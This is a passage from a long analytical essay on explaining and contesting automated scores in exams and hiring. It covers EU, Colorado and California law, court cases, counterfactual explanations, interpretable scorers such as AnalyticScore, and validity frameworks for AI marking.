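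The article has gaps. A board could accurately describe the system's role ("it supplied one of two marks") without explaining why the system gave a 3, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, who may know only what the provider's instructions contain. The right does not cover tools outside the high-risk category, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Its timing also depends on the postponed rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

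### What Colorado and California give after a bad result

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, sets a low threshold for when a tool materially influences a decision. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Besides the plain-language description of the tool's role, an applicant who is turned down can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used.

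None of this explains why she scored as she did. A letter saying "software from company X scored your application using your CV and test answers, and our recruiter considered the score" would arguably meet most of these requirements. The attorney general's rules could require more, since the law calls for standards on how deployers describe the tool's role.

Her right to correct factual errors, such as a wrong graduation date, does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A decent argument for that line is that a graduation date can be checked against a certificate, while a 3 for content is a judgement, and a right to "correct" judgements would open every low mark to negotiation. The EU court drew a similar line in 2017 in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam. It held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal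 data, but that he could not use the right of correction to fix wrong answers afterwards, though he could use it if, say, the examiners had mixed up his script with someone else's.

A score can be wrong even when the facts behind it are right. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports a settlement with consumers whose scores the American credit bureau Equifax had misreported to lenders because of a three-week coding error in 2022. A person in that position could check every entry in her file and find nothing to correct.

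Human review is what remains of the right to contest in Colorado. On paper, the review is strong. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and have access to the principal factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not default to that output. The applicant has no right to see the principal factors, so she can trigger a review but can't direct the reviewer to the likely mistake. The deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that rejects 10,000 applicants through one tool will probably say that rereading their files is not commercially reasonable. If the employer refuses, the applicant cannot sue under this law, because only the attorney general enforces it. Schools and colleges can use their existing procedures for inspecting and amending student records, as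 long as those procedures include a way to request correction and, where applicable, reconsideration.

California's privacy rules require businesses to explain more of their reasoning. On request, a business must tell a person what it used the technology for, how it used the output to reach the decision, and enough about the logic for her to understand how the technology turned her information into that output. It may leave out trade secrets. Californians also have a general right to correct inaccurate personal information, and the state's privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information. They may therefore be able to have a score corrected, although the business can refuse if it concludes, on all the evidence, that the score is probably accurate.

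California's rules are weaker on what people can do after they receive an explanation. A business generally need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. For hiring and admissions, it need not offer either if it uses the technology only to assess how well people would perform and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A California applicant may therefore learn the reasons for a decision but be unable to have it reviewed. In Colorado, an applicant may get a review without being told the reasons.

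In 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have gone further by requiring written notice to employees and job applicants. According to the National Law Review, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The legislature passed a successor, SB 947, in August 2026. It would let workers ask for the data behind an automated decision to fire or discipline them, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill covers only firing and discipline, so it would not help an applicant whom software ranks too low.

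### Teachers who could not check their own scores

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a 2017 federal case in Texas, is the best-known American ruling on a secret score for individual performance. The district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which estimates how much a teacher raised pupils' test results compared with what a statistical model predicted. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its software secret from both the teachers and the district, which admitted that it did not check the results.

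The district acknowledged that mistakes could occur, but told teachers it would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and might change everyone else's results.

The teachers first argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissal. The judge rejected this because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The teachers also argued that public employees facing dismissal are entitled to enough detail to show any error, and that nobody could show an error in a score that only SAS could compute. The judge allowed this claim to go to trial, finding that on the evidence so far the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge added that the need to protect the company's secrets did not defeat the claim, because if a public body's use of a secret algorithm for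 high-stakes decisions is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to drop the policy and leave the secrets protected.

The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores while the scores remained unverifiable. Because of the settlement, no court made a final ruling that the district had violated the constitution. Due process also binds only public employers. Still, the teachers got further by challenging the secrecy of the scores than by challenging their quality.

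Their demand was closer to the Vienna expert's than to the EU court's. A simple paragraph about pupil growth would have been easy to understand, but it would not have helped them find a miscalculation.

### Whether a match score is a consumer report

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, who applied for jobs at private companies in the United States, use an older law to sue Eightfold AI in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026). Eightfold's software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in a job. The complaint alleges that Eightfold adds information from outside the application, such as social media profiles and location data, and that employers often discard low-ranked candidates before a person reads their files.

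The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers more than credit. A "consumer report" includes any communication from a reporting agency that bears on someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, if the recipient is expected to use it as a factor in deciding on credit, insurance or employment. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply such reports. Kistler and Bhaumik say a 0 to 5 score sold to employers fits both definitions. They quote a 1969 Senate report's warning that a person who doesn't know that a report caused her rejection cannot "tell his side of the story".

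If the plaintiffs are right, applicants gain a chance to respond before the decision is final. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that the employer sends a notice before it acts on a report, waits a reasonable time, and sends a second notice if it goes ahead. The Act requires the first notice to include a copy of the report and lets the applicant dispute inaccurate information, which the agency must then investigate. The National Law Review quotes Kistler's complaint that without feedback "I can't address the issues". The plaintiffs don't have to prove that the software is biased. The National Law Review puts damages for wilful violations at $100 to $1,000 each.

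Eightfold denies the allegations and says it works with data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide. By late April 2026 the case had moved to federal court in northern California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's main argument, that it is not a reporting agency because it sells software that employers run for internal use. As of 1 October, the court had apparently yet to accept or reject this argument, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

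Earlier rulings offer Eightfold some support. Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" Function Is Not a Consumer Report* (2015) describes a federal court's 2015 ruling that these searches, which showed employers people who had worked with an applicant, were not consumer reports, partly because members had supplied the information themselves. But LinkedIn's tool listed contacts, while Eightfold's software evaluates the applicant. Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims* (2022) covers a decision that a retail customer's risk score fell outside the Act because it had no bearing on eligibility for credit. That reasoning is hard to apply to Eightfold because the Act names employment as a covered purpose. The plaintiffs also rely on 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that treats such scores as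 potential consumer reports, but the bureau withdrew it in 2025.

The dispute seems to depend on where the data came from. If Eightfold only processes an applicant's CV on the employer's behalf, its comparison with ordinary office software is fair. If it adds information that the applicant never submitted, she has exactly the problem Congress had in mind in 1970. Even if applicants win, they would find it much harder to dispute a score of 2.5 than a job title that Eightfold got wrong.

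### Counterfactual explanations

The EU court suggested that CK learn how different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this method in 2017 to explain automated decisions without revealing the model's internal workings. It identifies the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. For an input *x* and a scorer *f*, this means finding the *x′* closest to *x* for which *f(x′)* reaches the pass mark.

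For the failed essay, *x* is the ratings of 3, 4 and 5 for content, organisation and language, and the pass mark is 4.0.

| Change to the ratings | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | Fail |
| Content up one level | 4.1 | Pass |
| Organisation up one level | 3.8 | Fail |
| Language up one level | 3.6 | Fail |
| Organisation and language up one level each | 3.9 | Fail |
| Organisation up two levels | 4.1 | Pass |

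The smallest change that would have let the candidate pass is one more level for content. The board can tell her this in a sentence, and she learns where to direct her appeal and her revision. She also learns that contesting her language mark would be pointless, since even a perfect 6 would leave her short of a pass, at 3.6.

The table contains a second route, which is to gain two more levels for organisation. Both statements are true, but a board that reported only the second would lead her to work on paragraphing when her real problem was content. Someone has to decide what counts as the smallest change. With three ratings, the board can list every route, but a hiring tool with hundreds of inputs has too many to list.

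Some counterfactuals describe changes that nobody can make. Suppose CK had learned that she would have passed with a different address or date of birth. That would hardly help her get a phone contract next month, but it would give her an excellent reason to challenge the refusal.

The explanation also doesn't justify the rating itself, because "One more level for content" doesn't describe level 4 or show why her essay fell short of it. To find out, the board would have to edit the essay, run it through the scorer again and see which edits change the rating. A fuller answer to the opposing view might raise it to 4, which would be a legitimate reason for the 3. But 80 words of padding might also raise it, in which case the scorer is faulty and she should win her appeal. If the scorer is a language model, the board would have to run each version several times because its ratings can vary.

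A counterfactual found in this way is a claim about what the scorer does, so anyone with access to the same version can test it. This is an advantage over the explanations a model writes of its own behavior, which may not be true.

### Gaming, secrecy and vague reasons

Test makers worry that candidates who know how a scorer works will tailor their essays to it. How much this matters depends on what the board discloses. If candidates learn that content carries 60% of the mark and improve their content, the exam is working. If they learn that longer essays score higher, they will pad their essays, and the marks will mean less. The scorer is then at fault, and secrecy only hides the defect and may not hide it for long. Without access to the code of commercial scoring engines, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, built a program with students that generated meaningless essays the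 engines marked highly.

The objection is stronger when many detailed explanations can be collected. One candidate's feedback reveals little, but a coaching company with 5,000 feedback letters could work out a good deal about a feature-based engine and sell what it learned to candidates who can pay. This is a reason to withhold the individual weights of 1,500 features, which few candidates could use anyway, but only a weak reason to withhold a candidate's own ratings, the weighting of the three scales or the passages that counted against her.

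Dun & Bradstreet could have kept its formula a trade secret and still told CK what would have changed her result. When an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the EU's approach is better than Colorado's. Colorado law lets the deployer withhold whatever it considers a trade secret as long as it tells the person it has done so, and she has no easy way to check the claim. In the EU, an authority or court examines the material and decides whether the company can withhold it.

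The third objection, that the reasons people receive will be too general to use, is the hardest to answer because many of those reasons are too general. CK learned nothing from "equal weighting", and a Colorado applicant may learn no more from a description of a tool's "role". American credit law shows that legislators can require more specific reasons. Under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must be ready to give the specific principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders have worked under such rules since the 1970s, and they still use credit scoring despite gaming and disclosure.

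Credit scores have mostly come from formulas with a manageable list of inputs, so a lender can calculate which inputs lowered an applicant's score most. An exam board can do the same for a weighted sum of scores, but not for an individual score in that sum if a prompted language model produced it.

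## The view that the scorer itself must be interpretable

If nobody can explain why a language model gave a 3 for content, the board could use a different kind of model for scoring. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models an expert can read, and that adding explanations to unreadable models makes matters worse.

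### Why an added explanation can be wrong

A post-hoc explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the scoring model. Rudin points out that if it computed exactly what the original computes, the organisation could use it to make decisions and discard the original. So the two must differ in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a candidate reading hers can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

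Even an explanation that predicts every score correctly can give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it may not. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a stand-in model can use race to predict scores that the original calculated without it. In the same way, an explanation of an essay score might cite vocabulary only because candidates who know the subject tend to have a wider vocabulary. The candidate would then spend the months before her resit learning longer words. (Researchers also probe the internal activity of language models, but *Inside the Scorer* (2026), which examined 25 of them, concludes that they still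 lack the verifiable scores high-stakes tests need.)

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. A three-rule model predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The simple model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. COMPAS uses over 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of its forms will contain an error.

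An algorithm can search for short models like this by minimising

share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of complexity. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Rudin wants models to be short because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

She proposes two possible laws. The stronger would ban an unreadable model from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces an unreadable model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

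Most of her evidence comes from data that already consist of meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. Some hiring data, such as test scores and years of experience, have the same form, and her argument applies almost directly to them. Someone has to turn an essay into such columns first, and most of the difficulty lies in that step.

### From text to score in a feature-based engine

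E-rater, built in the 1990s for the GMAT, a business school admissions test, was one of the first feature-based engines used in a high-stakes test.

An engine of this kind starts by splitting the text into sentences and words and labelling the grammar. It then takes measurements such as the rate of spelling mistakes, the number of grammatical errors and the score on a standard readability formula, all of which appear in *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026). An engine needs more than one measurement, and *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) used 33, covering vocabulary, readability, sentence structure, cohesion, errors and length.

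Because an error rate and a word count are in different units, the engine converts each measurement *x* to a common scale:

z = (x − average) / standard deviation

An essay with z = 1 for length is one standard deviation longer than average. The builders then decide which measurements to keep. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) began with 5,986 candidate features for a French language certificate and cut them to 48 with the help of an expert teacher of French. The number of errors had the strongest correlation with the writer's level, at −0.79, compared with 0.43 for sentence length.

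Finally, the builders fit the weights. The predicted mark is

mark = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

and a regression finds the values of *b* that bring the predictions closest to the marks human examiners gave, usually by minimising the squared differences. The builders test the result on essays they held back.

Suppose an engine with only four measurements rated the failed candidate's essay for content. The numbers are invented.

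| Measurement | Her essay (z) | Weight | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (average essay) | | | 3.5 |
| Words related to the topic | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Phrases that introduce an opposing view | −1.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +0.5 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Length | +0.5 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| **Content rating** | | | **3.0** |

Under the board's weighting, the 3.0 produces her total of 3.5. Similar tables would break down the other two ratings. Every fraction of a mark has a source, and the explanation is faithful because it is the calculation.

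The table also shows two faults, either of which she could raise in an appeal. If one standard deviation of length is 80 words, adding 200 words without changing the other measurements would raise her rating by 0.5. The engine would round 3.5 up to 4, and she would pass with 4.1. Also, a list of stock phrases such as "critics argue" will miss her paragraph of counter-argument if it opens with "My grandmother sees it differently".

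A scoring engine that uses four measurements is easy to follow. With 48, let alone 1,500, an expert can check any one measurement and still not understand how the engine works as a whole. By Rudin's standard, many feature-based engines are only partly interpretable.

### The cost of hand-chosen features

Wilkens and colleagues compared eight models on 27,683 French essays, each rated by two examiners on the six-level European scale. The most accurate model combined a neural network's predictions with the 48 features. It gave the exact level 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the network alone. But its accuracy fell to about 40% on top-level essays, and it placed about 56% of them one level too low. The network alone showed no such drop. Wilkens and colleagues suggest that advanced writing depends on things like coherence and implied meaning, which simple measurements of words and sentences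 capture poorly. If that is right, the features raise average accuracy but make the scores of the strongest candidates less accurate.

Hand-chosen features also take work to design. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason for using generative AI, which might also score more accurately.

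The US government's 2023 mathematics challenge compared these approaches. More than a dozen teams, given about 250,000 marked responses for training, tried to predict human scores for ten questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the country's long-running survey of what pupils know. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023), all but one entry used a language model, and the entry without one missed the accuracy threshold on every question. Morris, Holmes and colleagues describe one of the two grand-prize entries in *Automated Scoring of Constructed Response Items in Math Assessment* (2024). On nine of the ten questions, its agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was within 0.05 of the agreement between human scorers.

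There was a separate, secondary award for interpretability. To win it, a team had to interpret its model clearly in terms of the construct and check it for bias between groups. Kim and colleagues report that no entry met the interpretability criteria.

The winners had nevertheless passed a review for transparency and fairness, in which the judges read each team's technical report before looking at its accuracy. In an earlier NAEP challenge, on reading, reviewers in 2021 similarly screened 15 entries for transparency, explainability and fairness and rejected three, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2023). The most accurate entries were models of the same type as BERT, whose workings nobody can read. A team can therefore satisfy a documentation requirement by thoroughly describing an unreadable model, so a regulator that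 wants readable scorers has to require them explicitly.

The 2023 result is good evidence that near-human accuracy and interpretability were hard to combine, but weaker evidence that combining them is impossible, because the main prizes were for accuracy and only one team tried to work without a language model.

### AnalyticScore

Kim and colleagues designed AnalyticScore (2025) so that a language model reads the student's work but does not decide the score. The design follows their four conditions for an interpretable scorer: faithfulness, groundedness (its inputs can be identified in the student's work), traceability (it works in defined steps) and interchangeability (a person can take over any step).

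The system scores answers of one to five sentences. One question asks how pandas in China and koalas in Australia are similar, and how both differ from pythons. In the first phase, the language model GPT-4.1 reads a set of students' answers and lists 15 statements they contain, such as "pandas and koalas each eat mainly one plant". The test's developers can edit the list.

In the second phase, a smaller language model compares each answer with each statement. It assigns a label of 2 if the answer contains a direct paraphrase of the statement, 1 for a partial paraphrase and 0 for none. It repeats the comparison until one label has come up three times. The system discards any reasoning the model writes.

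The third phase contains no language model. An ordinal logistic regression, a standard method for predicting ordered categories, learns from human-marked answers how much each label on each statement is worth. To score a new answer, it adds the weights that apply:

η = w₁(label 1) + w₂(label 2) + … + w₁₅(label 15)

It then compares the total η with a set of cut-offs, say 0.8 for a score of 1 and 1.7 for a score of 2. Suppose a partial statement about diet is worth 0.5, a full one is worth 1.2, and a full statement about pythons is worth 1.0. A student with a partial diet statement and a full python statement has a total of 1.5 and scores 1. If a marker reads the answer and decides that the diet statement was complete, the total rises to 2.2 and the score to 2.

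Kim and colleagues tested the system on ASAP-SAS, a public set of American schoolchildren's answers to ten science and reading questions. The table shows average agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| | AnalyticScore | Best unreadable scorer | Two human markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Reading, informational texts | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
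| Reading, literature | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| All ten questions | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The best unreadable scorer overall was the open model Llama, fine-tuned on marked answers and given the mark scheme. It led AnalyticScore by 0.18 on one reading question. But GPT-4.1, prompted with the mark scheme and ten examples of each score, averaged 0.63. A board choosing between GPT-4.1 prompted this way and AnalyticScore, the readable system, would have gained accuracy with AnalyticScore, provided it had enough marked answers to fit the weights.

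Neither system is obviously good enough for a high-stakes exam. Wilkens and colleagues cite a 2012 framework under which an automated scorer's agreement with human graders should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. On average, the best uninterpretable scorer barely meets this standard, and AnalyticScore misses it because its agreement is 0.16 below that of the humans.

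Part of the gap may arise because the regression adds up separate weights. If a mark scheme gives full marks only for both a similarity and a difference, a sum can't enforce that rule, because a student who makes several good points about similarity may reach the same total. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may miss such logic and suggest replacing it with a more complex method that people can still trace.

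English boards would also need marked answers to their new questions before they could fit the weights. Pearson, which has used automated scoring since 1998, says training a conventional model takes 2,000 to 5,000 human scores per question, according to The Hechinger Report's *A smarter robo grader*. A board using a readable system could instead set provisional weights by hand from its mark scheme, which is not possible with a neural network.

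### How large the accuracy cost is now

Papers on newer systems report a smaller loss of accuracy, or none. These systems use a concept bottleneck, in which a neural network rates the response on several named qualities and the final grade depends only on those ratings. *EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses eight qualities, including thesis clarity, use of evidence, grammar and critical thinking. The researchers built the system on four different networks and compared each version with the same network grading directly. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.3 percentage points to a gain of 1.0.

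In *REC-CBM*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved the design and tested it with five networks on three datasets. The version with the bottleneck graded more responses exactly right in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and it scored higher in 12 of the 15 on a measure that counts rare grades as heavily as common ones. On the test responses from ASAP 2.0, a dataset of 17,292 essays, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) graded 64.2% correctly with the bottleneck and 62.0% without it.

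Interpretable scorers lose between zero and about 0.06 in kappa, and those that lose least are also less readable. AnalyticScore shows a marker which statements it found in the answer, whereas EssayCBM shows a rating for "critical thinking" that the marker can use but can't trace to particular sentences.

Zhao and colleagues also compared AnalyticScore with fairly weak systems, namely older networks and prompted models of at most 14 billion parameters, which are far behind the leading models of late 2026. A stronger language model might widen the gap by scoring better directly, or narrow it by finding statements more reliably for a system like AnalyticScore. Published results may also overstate how well uninterpretable scorers perform. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found that nearly every paper using modern language models on ASAP-SAS left out either the usual kappa or some of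 the ten questions. Hardy also helped design AnalyticScore, but readers can check the papers for these omissions themselves.

Rudin's stronger proposed law would do little here until someone defines equal performance. Her weaker one would be useful immediately, because a board choosing a scorer for its own exam currently has to guess how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable one.

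### Readable features that measure the wrong thing

A formula can be clear and still reward padding, as the invented engine does by counting length. The number of language errors predicts a writer's level well in a French language test, where accuracy is part of what the test measures, but in a history essay the same feature would take content marks from a second-language writer who knows the history.

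Defenders of readable scorers reply that a neural network trained on the same marks may apply the same penalty without anyone noticing. With a readable engine, the board can delete the feature, refit the weights and see how much agreement the engine loses. It can also impose rules, for example that length may never raise a content rating. These options are an advantage only if someone inspects the engine, and Kim and colleagues themselves warn that an interpretable system can create a false sense of validity when nobody audits it.

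Interpreting the weights also takes some skill. When two features are correlated, as length and number of topic words are, the regression can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily, so a small or even negative weight on topic words would not show that they are unimportant.

### The unreadable model inside the readable one

AnalyticScore and the concept bottlenecks all rely on a model that nobody can interpret. The critic objects that they still leave an earlier step of the scoring unexplained, and for EssayCBM this is largely true. If a candidate asks why she got a 2 for critical thinking, the system cannot explain it any better than the board could explain the 3 for content.

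AnalyticScore has a better defence, because its language model labels student answers on points that a person can check in seconds. It is much easier to tell whether a student's answer says that pandas eat mainly one plant than whether its content deserves a 3. A marker who can see that the label is right doesn't need to know how the model reached it.

Kim and colleagues tested the labels against the majority view of seven people, using 50 pairs of answers and statements in each subject area. A small version of Llama, trained to do the labelling, reached a kappa of about 0.90 in science, 0.72 on informational texts and 0.81 on literature. GPT-4.1-mini reached about 0.53 on literature. Both models were sometimes unreliable on partial paraphrases, and the people did not agree especially well among themselves either. A marker who checks the labels will therefore find some that are open to dispute,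 mostly where a student has only partly made a point, and these can decide a borderline score.

The corresponding figures are lower for concept bottlenecks. On ASAP 2.0, the best version of REC-CBM with RoBERTa matched the reference rating for a concept about 64% of the time. Language models produced the reference ratings, and experts reviewed them. Chaudhary and colleagues accept that a wrong concept rating can produce a misleading explanation.

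The final grade does at least depend on the concept ratings, as described. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the ratings with wrong ones, grading accuracy fell by as much as 30 to 45 percentage points. Substituting correct ratings barely improved accuracy, but the researchers changed the ratings the model was most confident about, and many of those were probably right already. The test therefore doesn't show how much a teacher would improve grades by correcting the doubtful ones.

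Training can also make the labels misleading. EssayCBM learns its concept ratings and its grades together, so training may shift the "grammar" rating to make the final grade more accurate, even if the rating then reflects something other than grammar. REC-CBM reduces this risk by training the concept ratings first and freezing them. A buyer should ask which method a vendor used, because the screen would look the same either way.

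### Publishing the weights

Rudin answers the fear of gaming by arguing that a system people can game was probably badly designed. The invented engine certainly is badly designed, since adding 200 words of padding is enough to pass.

Her answer is inadequate for essays, because almost any simple measure of writing is a proxy for something else. A candidate can learn to write "critics argue" without giving a counter-argument. Removing length from the scoring would help, but stock phrases and unusual words would still raise the score.

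Statements specific to one question are harder to exploit. AnalyticScore's list is in effect a detailed mark scheme, which a board would keep secret before the exam and could publish afterwards. A student who knows that the answer should mention diet, and can explain why, has learned what the question was testing. A student could instead list every plausible statement and hope that some count, but AnalyticScore's statements come from real answers, including mistaken ones, so the regression can give wrong statements a negative weight.

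If an exam board sets new questions each session, last year's list is of little use to a coaching company. But general weights for vocabulary and length stay useful as long as the board keeps the same scoring engine.

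## The view that proof of validity and fairness matters more than explanation

A scoring engine can reward padding even when people can see exactly how it works, so those who put proof first would rather exam boards spent their money on evidence that scores reflect knowledge of the subject, and do so as well for second-language writers as for everyone else. If that evidence is good, they would accept an engine whose workings nobody can understand. They add that exam boards have always relied on human examiners, whose thinking nobody can inspect either.

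### Human markers as black boxes

An examiner who gives an essay 3 for content can usually justify the mark in a sentence, but that sentence may not describe how she reached it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that people are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A loan officer may decide within seconds because the applicant is well dressed. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may then look for a precedent to support it.

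Zerilli and colleagues object that regulators want to see a machine's inner workings but accept ordinary reasons from people. They do not oppose a right to an explanation. They criticise a House of Lords committee that wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in some fields, even if it was less accurate. An exam board that followed this advice could reject an automated scorer and leave candidates with less accurate marks from human examiners whose reasoning is just as hidden.

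Human marks can be poor. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes 17 American law professors marking the same essays without a guide. The intraclass correlation between any one professor's marks and those of colleagues was only 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Testing organisations manage this problem largely by checking the marks. Two examiners mark a sample of scripts independently, and supervisors slip scripts with agreed marks into each examiner's pile to detect marking that has drifted from the standard. ETS's best-practice guide covers human ratings and computer-generated scores in a single framework for validity evidence.

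In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but still holds machines to a higher standard. Hill argues that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, so we know roughly what to expect from it. AI systems, by contrast, change quickly and learn from very different data, and they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to spot. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

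Hill has a point about exams. A tired examiner mismarks one pile of scripts, but a faulty model can repeat its mistake on every script in the country, and the next version may make a different one. This supports testing each version at least as strongly as it supports explaining each mark. Even a well-written explanation of one candidate's mark is unlikely to reveal a new form of discrimination, whereas comparing thousands of scores might. The proof view has more difficulty with discrimination against a group that nobody thought to compare.

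### From response to decision

Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, set out the usual way of organising this evidence in a 1992 article and a longer chapter in 2006. On Kane's account, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test score, not to the score itself. A board therefore has to defend its interpretation or use by stating and supporting each step from the candidate's response to the decision. For the failed essay, the steps are roughly as follows:

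| Step | What the board assumes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| From response to score | The 3 reflects the quality of the content under the mark scheme | Agreement with expert markers; tests of what moves the rating |
| From this score to scores in general | Another question, marker or day would have given a similar result | Repeat marking; results on other questions |
| From scores to ability | People who do well on these essays know the subject | Coursework, teachers' ratings, later results |
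| From ability to decision | Candidates below 4.0 should not get the qualification | How the board set the pass mark; effects on different groups |

A validity argument fails if any one step is bad, however strong the others are. An AI marker that agreed perfectly with examiners would be little use if the question mostly tested typing speed. Much of the research on AI marking covers only the first step and part of the second.

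Experts can compare a feature-based engine's list of features with the mark scheme, which provides some of the evidence for the first step. A prompted language model has no such list. Casabianca and colleagues, who tried GPT-4 on answers from three standardised tests for their 2025 paper, conclude that generative scoring therefore needs more evidence than feature-based scoring. They also want evidence that repeated scoring gives consistent results.

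The board now has to test for what it could once have found by inspection. It would score the same responses repeatedly, try different wordings of the prompt, and start again when the provider updates the model. Consistency can depend heavily on settings. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, cites an experiment by Xue and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each response five times. Agreement between the runs, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.985 with the randomness setting at 0 and 0.750 with it at 1. Across the models Xue and colleagues tested, consistency was not associated with accuracy.

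The prompt also affects how accurately a language model grades. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two university computer science exams, found that a model marked good-faith attempts far too low, a failure that an evaluation with a single prompt would have missed. The study recommends against adopting a grader on the basis of good results from one prompt. It reports the direction of the errors as well as their size, so that readers can see which students they hurt.

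### The 2012 framework and its thresholds

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) turned this kind of argument into a working procedure at ETS in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. They first check whether the scoring method suits the purpose of the test, and then how well its scores agree with human scores. They also examine whether the scores relate sensibly to independent measures of the same ability, whether they stay consistent across tasks and versions of the test, and how they affect the population as a whole and groups within it.

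People remember the framework for its numerical limits. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists the ones that testing programmes commonly take from it.

| Check | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa, or correlation, between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Drop from the kappa between two human markers | Less than 0.10 |
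| Standardised mean difference between machine and human scores | Less than 0.15 |

The standardised mean difference is the machine's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It shows whether the machine is generous or harsh overall. The 0.70 threshold is a convention, and quite a lenient one for a decision about someone's future. It is based on the fact that 0.70² is 0.49, which means the machine's scores account for about half of the variation in the human ones.

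The framework is still in use. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's school tests, lists exact agreement, kappa and the standardised mean difference among its evaluation metrics. Wilkens and colleagues cited the thresholds in 2026 for their French certificate. But Williamson, Xi and Breyer wrote their high-stakes guidelines for machines that complement human scoring, so a board that cites the 0.70 threshold to justify machine-only marking is applying the framework beyond its intended use.

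Academic practice is less settled. Li, Kurimchak and colleagues (2026) are reviewing 107 studies in *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI* because it was unclear how researchers were testing the validity, reliability and fairness of generative scoring, or what they were finding.

A scorer can also pass the usual checks and fail a more demanding one. Casabianca and colleagues examine a measure that compares the machine with the "true score", meaning the average mark a response would get from a great many human markers:

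PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the machine's scores against the true scores) / (variance of the true scores)

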